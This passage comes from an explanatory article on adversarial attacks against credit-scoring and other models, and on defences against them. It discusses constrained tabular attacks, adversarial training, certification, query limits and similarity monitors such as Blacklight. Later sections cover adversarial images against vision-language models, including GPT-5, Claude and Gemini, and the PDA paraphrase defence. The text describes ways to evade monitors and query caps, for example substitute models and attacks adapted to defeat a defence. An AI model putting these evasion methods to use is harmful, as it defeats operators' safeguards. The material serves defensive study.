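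The two loan models ranked loans about equally well, but the random forest was much harder to fool. Retraining on MoEvA2's examples helped the forest more, cutting the attack's success rate to 3.90%, but only to 85.20% for the neural network. Retraining reduced the rate from 100% to 0.8% for the botnet-detection neural network, but only from 39.30% to 37.69% for the malware-detection random forest. So the overdraft model's apparently complete recovery is not typical.

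Simonetto and colleagues also tried giving the models extra inputs. Each one records whether exactly one of two existing inputs is at or above its average, and an altered record counts as valid only if these extra values are correct. The extra inputs reduced the attack's success rate on the loan forest to 19.73%, or to 0.77% when combined with retraining. But a real applicant wouldn't have to get these values right, because the lender's software would calculate them from the form. Some of the measured protection may therefore come from making the attack's search harder in a way that wouldn't affect a real applicant.

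### When a weak attack makes a model look strong

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) combined an improved gradient attack with the genetic search, using the slow search only where the fast attack failed. They tested the combination, called CAA, on five types of neural network. The table shows the share of bad Lending Club loans that each network still identified:

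| Network | No attack | C-PGD | CAA | After adversarial training, no attack | After adversarial training, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All five networks looked perfectly robust against C-PGD, but four of them failed almost completely against CAA. Adversarial training protected TabTransformer and RLN, did little for VIME, and ruined the other two. Afterward, TabNet missed every bad loan even without an attack.

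How researchers program an attack may matter as much as which attack they choose. An earlier version of the paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), reported that C-PGD reduced RLN's accuracy on these loans to 1.9%, whereas the later version reports 68.3%. Both versions appear to use the same network, data and permitted distance, but their formulas for the attack's steps differ slightly, which may explain the gap.

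CAA has since become a standard test. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto (2024) used it to compare more than 200 models in finance, healthcare and security.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the result depends on when the test applies the rules. They attacked the same kind of neural network, with the same limit on the size of the change, and handled the rules in three ways. The table gives the number of valid records that changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs:

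| How the test handles the rules | Lending Club loans | Online card payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack freely, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair it and change only what the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

The test set held roughly 26,800 loans. An owner who discarded invalid records after the search would have found about four successful attacks, while one who applied the rules during the search would have found thousands. The count includes every changed prediction, so some of these attacks may make the model refuse good borrowers, which no applicant would want.

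For the online card payments, limiting the attack to inputs that a fraudster controls removed nearly all the successes, because the model relied mostly on inputs the fraudster can't change. For the loans, the same limit increased the number of successes. An attacker can't gain from having fewer options, so the less restricted search must have missed some attacks. The less restricted search left 22% of its records invalid, compared with none for the restricted search.

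AURORA, a testing tool from November 2026, gives unrealistic records less weight instead of excluding them. Altered records within a set distance of the original count in full, and those at twice that distance count for a tenth (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026, *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*). This makes different attacks easier to compare, but an impossible record can still affect the result. The validity checks listed in the paper cover only errors in categories, such as a loan with two purposes, so an incorrect instalment might go unnoticed.

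### Training against one attack and facing another

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained models against one attack and tested them against others, because a lender can't know in advance which attack it will face. They used nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and three kinds of model: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network, and a transformer. The attacks could change only the applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, credit-card balance and utilisation, loan purpose, and postcode.

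Three of the attacks use the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, PGD takes many small steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, sets some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories at random. Altered examples made up a fifth of those used in the adversarial training.

The table shows the share of defaulters that the transformer identified. "Mixed" means that the training included all four attacks:

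| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| FGSM | 68.4% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| PGD | 73.9% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| DeepFool | 72.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Noise | 72.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 70.3% |
| Mixed | 75.0% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

Training against FGSM also protected the model against PGD, a close relative, but not against noise, and training on noise didn't protect it against FGSM or PGD. These shares depend partly on where each model draws the line between approval and refusal. The area under the ROC curve doesn't, because it measures how often the model ranks a repaid loan above a defaulted one. Under noise, this area was 0.864 with ordinary training, 0.858 after FGSM training, and 0.879 after training on noise. Niewzwaag and colleagues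 found the same pattern in loans from another company, Prosper, and recommend mixed training when a lender doesn't know what to expect.

The highest figures in the table are less reassuring than they look. After FGSM training, the transformer caught 94.4% of defaulters with altered records but only 68.4% of those with unaltered records. An attack shouldn't make defaulters easier to catch. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the inputs by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The gradient attacks also seem to have altered only the defaulters' records, since each model approved the same share of good loans with and without the attack. The model could therefore learn to treat an altered record as a sign of default, even though some good borrowers also exaggerate in real applications.

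Another problem is that the logistic regression test must have used records altered against a different model, presumably the one with ordinary training. After FGSM training, logistic regression caught 71.0% of unaltered defaulters and 86.8% of altered ones. In a linear model, a step along the model's own gradient always moves the score in the attacker's favour, so an attack on the retrained model could not have raised the detection rate. The test therefore shows that retraining stops attacks prepared in advance on the old model. An attacker who probed the retrained model would probably do better.

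The changes may also be unrealistic. FGSM and PGD could move each input by a tenth of its range. The highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million, so if the researchers kept that value, either attack could add about $870,000 to an applicant's income. They removed some outliers but don't say what limit they set for income.

### What a failed search leaves open

A search that finds no adversarial input shows only that this search failed within its budget. In the 2021 tests on botnet traffic, MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92% of records after 100 rounds, 99.48% after 500, and 100% after 1,000. An owner who stopped at 100 rounds would have thought the model fairly safe. In the 2024 tests, the RLN botnet detector's accuracy was 94.0% against a search of 100 rounds, below 40% at 200, and zero at 1,000. Two other detectors, TabTransformer and STG, resisted the search at every budget tested, but a longer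 or different search might still succeed.

Measuring the success rate at several budgets is more informative than measuring it at one. On the loan network, MoEvA2 succeeded on 95.45% of records after 50 rounds, 97.48% after 100, and 98.45% after 200, so more rounds would have changed little. If the rate levels off near zero, the owner has better evidence of safety than a single failed search, though a different method might still succeed.

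The rules may also be wrong. If they are too loose, the test reports attacks that nobody could carry out, and if they are too strict, it misses real ones. Researchers have set different rules even for the same lender. Simonetto and colleagues treated 28 of the 47 inputs in their Lending Club data as changeable, while Niewzwaag and colleagues allowed changes to only six columns. The 2021 study also limited every input to the range in its training data, so it couldn't test what happens when someone claims a higher income than any borrower in that data.

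The model is also only one part of the system that makes the decision. The 2023 version of the CAA paper notes that a system in use may calculate extra inputs that outsiders never see and quarantine records that break its rules. A test of the model alone can therefore exaggerate the danger. It can also miss a fault elsewhere, such as an error in the software that prepares the inputs. The Gmail experiment was more convincing than most because the researchers sent a file through the whole system.

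Test results can help attackers too. At NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference, researchers reported that a text classifier's sensitivity to word changes can serve as a proxy for its accuracy when no correct labels are available. They also found that attacks were more effective when guided by the same sensitivity values. A lender has a similar reason to keep its list of influential answers private.

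### Proving that no attack exists

Certified robustness replaces the search for adversarial inputs with a proof that, for a given input, no change within a stated distance can alter the model's decision.

For a linear model, the certified distance is the number of points the applicant needs divided by the norm of the weights. For the applicant on the lender's website, this is 4.95, the same as the shortest straight-line change to the boundary, so no smaller change can get her approved. But the certificate doesn't rule out inflating her income by 13.3, which is outside that distance. The certificate is useful only if the distance reflects what applicants can really do.

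Decision trees are harder to certify. A quick method finds the highest score each tree could give within the permitted changes, adds these scores, and checks whether the total reaches the threshold. Suppose an applicant needs 8 more points to be approved. One tree adds 5 if her income is above 60, and another adds 5 if it is below 55. The quick method counts both and gets 10, so it can't certify the refusal. But her income can't meet both conditions, so she can gain at most 5 points and the refusal is safe. The quick method fails to certify many safe decisions, though it never certifies an unsafe one.

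An exact method has to work out which combinations of branches can occur together. If only a few inputs can change, the owner can try every combination. If a tree model distinguishes 22 settings for each of six changeable answers, there are about 113 million combinations. At a million predictions a second, checking them all takes less than two minutes per applicant and covers large lies as well as small ones. With 200 settings per answer, it would take about two years. The Luxembourg bank's forest could contain up to 127,500 splits, far too many to check this way.

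Solvers avoid trying every combination, but they can also be slow. Ghamizi and colleagues tried an existing method that turns a forest into logical formulas and gives them to a solver. If the solver finishes without finding a solution, that proves the forest is safe. They ran it on a public credit dataset with only simple rules and half as many inputs as the bank's. After 20 hours, it had found no valid adversarial example, and they concluded that the method doesn't scale. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) likewise notes that certified methods often work poorly on large tables whose columns have different kinds of rules, which limits their use in finance.

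Even a complete proof of robustness covers only the model and the inputs that the owner specified. It also guarantees only that a decision will stay the same, not that it is correct, so a model that approved every applicant would count as robust.

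## What can an operator do about the weaknesses?

Suppose the lender's search has found the pair of answers from the earlier example. Claiming both a savings account and a permanent job raises an applicant's score from 0.3 to 0.7, past the threshold of 0.5, but claiming only one has no effect.

The lender should first find out whether past borrowers who really had both repaid more often. If they did, the model is right about them, and the problem is that nobody checks the form. If they didn't, the model has learned a false rule, and checking the form won't correct it.

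### Checking or removing an answer

Checking one of the two answers stops an applicant who has neither a job nor a savings account, because she has to lie about both. But an applicant who has a savings account and no job needs to lie only about the job, so a lender that checks only savings will still approve him. If the four combinations of true answers are equally common, checking one answer stops two thirds of the people who could gain by lying.

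The lender needs to check only the applicants who claim both. If a quarter of 10,000 honest applicants do, the lender makes 2,500 checks, which cost $25,000 at $10 each. If only one in a hundred does, the 100 checks cost $1,000.

Removing an answer is easier but can make things worse. Suppose the lender drops the savings question and refits the model. Half of the applicants with a permanent job used to score 0.7 and half 0.3, so the new model gives all of them 0.5, which is just enough for approval. Applicants who needed two lies to get approved now need only one. If the lender drops both questions, everyone scores 0.4 and nobody gets a loan.

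### Changing the model

The lender can also make the model monotonic, so that increasing the value of an answer can move the score in only one direction. Hall, writing for O'Reilly, recommends such models partly because they are easier to debug. The constraint changes nothing for this pair, because claiming a job or savings never lowers the score even without it. It helps when a model raises the score for something that should count against the applicant, such as a narrow range of high debts that a tree model happens to approve.

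In spam filtering, the same constraint can prevent attacks that add innocent words to a message. If no word may lower a message's spam score, adding such words doesn't help it get past the filter, but the filter also can't use them as evidence that a message is legitimate. The constraint doesn't cover blank entries. Hall's own credit-card model was monotonic but still treated a missing repayment status like the best one.

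Retraining on false applications, marked as refusals, is harder than retraining on altered pictures. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a model can in principle learn to ignore the alteration. A false claim to a job and savings can produce exactly the same record as a true one. Treat the score as the estimated chance of repayment, and let q be the share of liars among the applicants who claim both. The retrained model gives all of them the same score:

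score = 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q

The lender approves all of them if q is at most one half, and otherwise refuses them all, including the honest ones. Retraining works better when something else on the form reveals the lie, such as a permanent job that started last week. Even then, the lender can't assume the model will resist other lies, since Niewzwaag and colleagues found that training against one attack gave little protection against an unrelated one.

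### Screening and second opinions

Hall recommends screening live applications for the combinations found in testing, which works well if those combinations are rare among honest applicants. If a quarter of honest applicants have both a job and savings, screening for that combination delays a quarter of honest applications.

It may be more useful to look for signs that someone is exploiting the model. One sign is an applicant who returns an hour after a refusal with two better answers. Another is a sudden change in which of the model's internal rules are active. In Hall's example, a final branch of a decision tree that covered 0.1% of the training data receives 75% of an hour's applications. Someone may have discovered that branch and told others, though an advertising campaign that brought in unusual customers could look similar.

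The lender then has to decide what to do with a suspicious application. Sending it to an employee helps catch a lie only if the employee can find out something that isn't on the form the model saw, for example by calling the applicant's employer.

Hall also proposes scoring each application with a simple, trusted benchmark model alongside the main model. If the two scores differ too much, the lender records the case and either uses the benchmark's score or sends the application for review.

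This wouldn't catch the lie about a job and savings. With A for the savings account and B for the job, and the four combinations equally common, the linear model that best fits the original scores is:

benchmark score = 0.2 + 0.2 × A + 0.2 × B

| Answers claimed | Main model | Benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

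The difference is the same for everyone, and both models approve anyone who claims both answers. A benchmark is useful only when the main model has a weakness that the benchmark doesn't share. For example, a blank repayment status cut one customer's predicted risk to 15.1% in Hall's credit-card model. If a benchmark that ignores this entry put her risk at 40%, the 25-point gap would be a good reason to review her case.

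Two models trained on the same records may share many weaknesses, which is also why attacks transfer between models. The owner therefore has to test the main model and the benchmark model together, by searching for inputs that fool the main model without making the two models' predictions differ much. Hall adds that the benchmark model also needs protection from tampering.

### The cost of false alarms

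Any screen will also flag some honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them lie, and the comparison with the benchmark flags 80 of the liars and 5% of the honest applicants. That is 495 false alarms, so about six in every seven flagged applications are honest.

If each review costs $30 and exposes every lie, the lender pays $17,250, or about $216 per liar caught. Some honest applicants will also give up while they wait. If one in ten does, and each would have earned the lender $200, the cost rises to about $339 per liar. The reviews are well worth that cost if a bad loan loses $5,000.

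If only one applicant in 10,000 lies, the same screen produces about 500 false alarms and costs over $30,000 per liar caught. The screen is just as accurate as before, but there are far fewer liars to find. A lender therefore needs to estimate how many applicants lie, which it can do by thoroughly checking a random sample.

The same reasoning applies to adversarial training, which usually costs some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when this is worth paying. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model is no worse on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then break even when:

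accuracy lost = accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a loss of no more than 0.95 points.

Some errors cost more than others, though. Raff and colleagues point out that a lender may recover some money from an ordinary borrower who defaults, but not from a fraudster who has moved the money abroad. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as another error, the same accounting justifies using a robust model that is only 86.3% accurate.

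The assumption that robust models stop attacks is too generous. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, report figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures. They compare its ordinary version with one that uses an adversarially trained image encoder:

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2% | 44.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 82.8% | 70.3% |

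By the formula, the trained version is the better choice once 4% of pictures are attacks. With the measured accuracies, and if all errors are equally harmful, the break-even point is about 12%. Few services are likely to face that many attacks, so most would probably benefit from the trained version only if a successful attack did much more damage than an ordinary mistake.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models. They also say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The extra computation matters less to a lender with a small model and twenty inputs than to a company that trains large neural networks.

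### Why hiding the gradient is weak protection

Some defences make a model's gradient useless to an attacker without making the model harder to fool. Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking. In the earlier income and debt example, the lender could return a score of 0 for every refusal and 100 for every approval. The slope would then be zero almost everywhere, so even a white-box attacker couldn't use it to find a direction. But the decision boundary wouldn't move, so an applicant with a debt of 12 would still need an income of 63.3. She could use a substitute model with a smooth score to find out which way to change her figures.

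Papernot's group showed this with defensive distillation, which Papernot had helped to develop. The owner trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the plain labels. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a number called the temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The owner then sets the temperature back to 1, which makes the second network's outputs so extreme that small changes to an input barely affect them.

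The researchers tested distillation at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 on their own digit classifier, because the commercial services didn't offer it. Distillation protected the classifier from a single-step attack that used the classifier's own gradient. The same attack succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on a substitute. They think distillation shrinks the classifier's gradients near the training examples, while the substitute is an ordinary network whose gradients are still usable.

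Adversarial training did better, but only when it covered large enough changes. The researchers trained digit classifiers on images altered by 0.15 or 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and attacked them with changes of 0.3 and 0.4:

| Change used in training | Change used in the attack | Success using the target's gradient | Success using a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
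| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After training at 0.15, an attacker with only a substitute did better than one with the target's own gradient. More information shouldn't make an attacker weaker, so this is a warning sign of gradient masking. An owner who ran only the white-box test with changes of 0.3 would have reported that one attack in ten succeeds, although almost four in ten could succeed with a substitute.

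Training at 0.3 removed this pattern and nearly stopped attacks of the same size. Slightly larger changes still worked fairly often. These tests used only the single-step attack, so a stronger attack might succeed more often. Papernot and colleagues concluded that defending against large changes is more promising than defending against tiny ones.

How an owner carries out the training also matters. The researchers first tried it on Google's service, which did not let customers generate new adversarial examples at every training step, so they occasionally added large batches of them instead. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary digits and 100% of the adversarial ones made with a substitute after six rounds of training.

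### Revealing less in each answer

Ilyas and colleagues found that hiding scores makes some attacks much slower. But later label-only attacks need far fewer queries than theirs, and the substitute models that fooled Amazon's and Google's services learned from labels alone.

Rounding the scores is a milder option. Suppose the lender with the income and debt formula rounds its scores to the nearest 5. The applicant's true score of 42 now appears as 40, and another $1,000 of income raises it to 42.6, which appears as 45, so she might think income matters far more than it does. With more queries, she can find two incomes at which the displayed score changes, about $50,800 and $59,200. The true score rises 5 points over that difference of about $8,300, which gives the correct slope of 0.6 points per $1,000. Finding two such points for income and two for debt takes about 40 queries by repeated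 halving, compared with three queries without rounding. The extra queries would be a nuisance if each one required a loan application, but not if she could use a free quote page.

The lender could also add random noise to each score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, one comparison can't reveal a slope of 0.6, but the applicant can measure it to within 0.2 by averaging about 200 pairs of queries. If she raises her income by ten thousand dollars at a time instead of one thousand, two pairs are enough. Larger steps work this well only because the formula is linear.

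If the lender adds noise only to the displayed score, the decision remains exact and an attacker can use it. If the noise also affects the decision, an honest applicant with a true score of 51 has a 31% chance of being refused.

Lenders can't fully hide how they make decisions, because US law entitles declined applicants to the main reasons. An applicant who learns that her debt was too high knows which answer to change if she reapplies.

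### Limiting and watching queries

An operator can limit how many predictions each user obtains. Hall suggests extra authentication, a cap on rapid requests, and perhaps a deliberate delay before each answer. A delay alone does little, since one second per query adds less than three hours to a search of 10,000 queries. A cap is more effective against attacks that need many queries. The table shows how long some of the attacks described earlier would take through one account with 100 predictions a day. The query counts come from different tasks, so they can only be compared roughly.

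| Attack | Queries | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack, one photograph | 2.7 million | 74 years |
| HopSkipJump, one photograph | 5,000 | 50 days |
| Training a substitute for digits, then any number of images | 800 | 8 days |
| Attack guided by a pretrained substitute, one photograph | 100 | 1 day |
| M-Attack, one picture | 0 | None |

The cap also works only if the attacker has a single account. Papernot and colleagues note that several users can share the queries, which makes the attack hard to detect. Authentication therefore matters, since a limit per account has little effect if anyone can open fifty accounts. A lender already identifies its applicants, so its weak point is more likely to be an instant quote that doesn't require a name.

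Papernot and colleagues also suggest using a more complex model or one with more inputs, since both increased the number of queries needed to train a substitute. This advice is doubtful for a lender, because each extra question on the form may give applicants something else to lie about, and a complex model is harder for its owner to test.

The operator can look for queries that resemble one another instead of counting queries. An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends many slightly different versions of the same input, which ordinary customers rarely do. Blacklight, a monitor for image services that Huiying Li and colleagues published in 2022, reduces each picture to a short fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear, then computes a code for each of many overlapping pieces of the picture and keeps a small selection of these codes. Two pictures that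 share enough codes are probably versions of the same one.

Li's group tested Blacklight against eight query attacks, and it detected all of them, often after a handful of queries. Because it compares pictures from all users, opening a new account did not help the attacker. Attacks designed with such monitors in mind have since made them considerably less effective.

Storing and comparing short fingerprints takes much less storage and computation than doing the same with whole pictures. False alarms may be a bigger problem. If a monitor wrongly flags one query in a thousand, a service that receives a million queries a day gets 1,000 false alarms a day. Keeping fingerprints longer also makes it more likely that two innocent pictures will match, such as copies of a popular image.

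Hall proposes something similar for tabular data. The owner compares each new application with recent ones and sends it to a person for review if any are similar. On a form with twenty answers, this would flag many innocent people, since two teachers of the same age in the same town may give nearly identical answers. It could also flag honest applicants who resubmit to correct a mistake or try a different loan amount.

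Hall also suggests that the owner could later train the model to count a high number of similar applications against the applicant. But a malicious person could then harm an honest applicant by submitting copies of the applicant's form, so sending such cases to an employee seems safer.

### Attacks that send no test queries

None of these controls stops an attacker who works entirely on substitute models. With M-Attack, the first picture the service receives is the finished one, so the operator has no series of similar queries to detect and the attacker doesn't reach a query limit. Hiding the scores doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't use them. A dishonest loan applicant could do the same by practising on a model trained on public loan records.

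The operator then has to rely on how the system handles that one input. Google's scrambling of file bytes with a secret key is one such defence. For models that answer questions about pictures, Xu and colleagues propose PDA (Paraphrase–Decomposition–Aggregation), which needs neither retraining nor access to the model's internals.

PDA asks the picture model about the same picture in several ways. In the main tests, a language model first writes five versions of the user's question without seeing the picture, so the attack can't influence the wording. It then splits each version into three simpler questions, such as whether an object is present or what colour it is. The picture model answers all 15. The language model combines each group of three answers into one, and PDA takes the majority of the five results. The idea is that an alteration that misleads the model on one question may not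 mislead it on all the others.

Xu and colleagues altered pictures to fool LLaVA and sent them to three commercial models. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Recognising objects, no defence | Recognising objects, PDA | Answering questions, no defence | Answering questions, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 76% | 81% | 90% |
| Claude | 61% | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini | 67% | 72% | 76% | 86% |

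Some of this improvement may be unrelated to the attack. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, PDA also raised object recognition accuracy on unaltered pictures from 62.5% to 75.8%, so asking more questions seems to help with that task in general. For question answering, PDA changed LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than one point, so the gains on attacked pictures are better evidence that PDA counters the attack.

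The strongest results come from white-box attacks on LLaVA limited to 2 brightness levels out of 255. PDA raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 24.8% to 57.0% for objects and from 44.5% to 75.4% for questions. Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about PDA and designed alterations to work across many paraphrases. Accuracy fell only a little, to 53% for objects and 70% for questions in the worst cases.

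Simple changes to the picture helped almost as much. When the operator altered the picture at random, as is often done in training image models, accuracy reached 55% and 70%. With JPEG compression, it reached 51% and 68%. Combining PDA with the random alterations gave 67% and 80%. However, the adaptive attackers targeted only PDA's questions, so the simpler defences might do worse against an attacker who expected them.

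The full version of PDA took 15.5 seconds per picture on one graphics card, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence. A version with five questions and a vote took 5.5 seconds. An operator that pays per call for a commercial model would pay for up to 15 calls per picture instead of one, plus the use of the language model. The operator could reserve PDA for decisions where an error would have serious consequences.

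It isn't clear how well PDA would protect against the best current attacks. The black-box tests on open models used older methods, including AnyAttack, which does far worse than M-Attack on commercial models. The tests measured whether the model gave correct answers, not whether an attacker could make it produce a chosen description.

### What the rules ask

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but those that detect financial fraud do not. A lender's scoring model would therefore fall under Article 15, while a separate model that detects false applications might not.

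The article doesn't specify a maximum attack success rate, which attacks providers should test, or how many queries they should allow. Technical standards are supposed to give more detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites this delay and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons compliance has been harder than expected.

That regulation also postponed the requirements, which were due to apply to credit-scoring systems from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. European lenders therefore have almost another year before Article 15 applies to their scoring models.

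US regulators ask for less. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued voluntary guidance in April 2026, which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance lists a model's assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limits among the sources of risk. It doesn't list attackers, but a false income is a poor-quality input, and much of the advice would help against attacks too. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. The regulators also mention comparing it with other models, which is close to Hall's benchmark. They expect banks to monitor models bought from vendors too, even if the vendor keeps the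 code secret.

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of this guidance. In April the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of these systems. On 4 November, the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework to help OCC examiners assess banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". In a footnote, the OCC (2026) explains that the April principles still apply to other models and that the new framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic ones.

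A loan model built from decision trees therefore remains under the April guidance, while examiners might use the new framework for a multimodal model that reads photographs of payslips. The framework covers testing and cybersecurity, and suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. But it sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.
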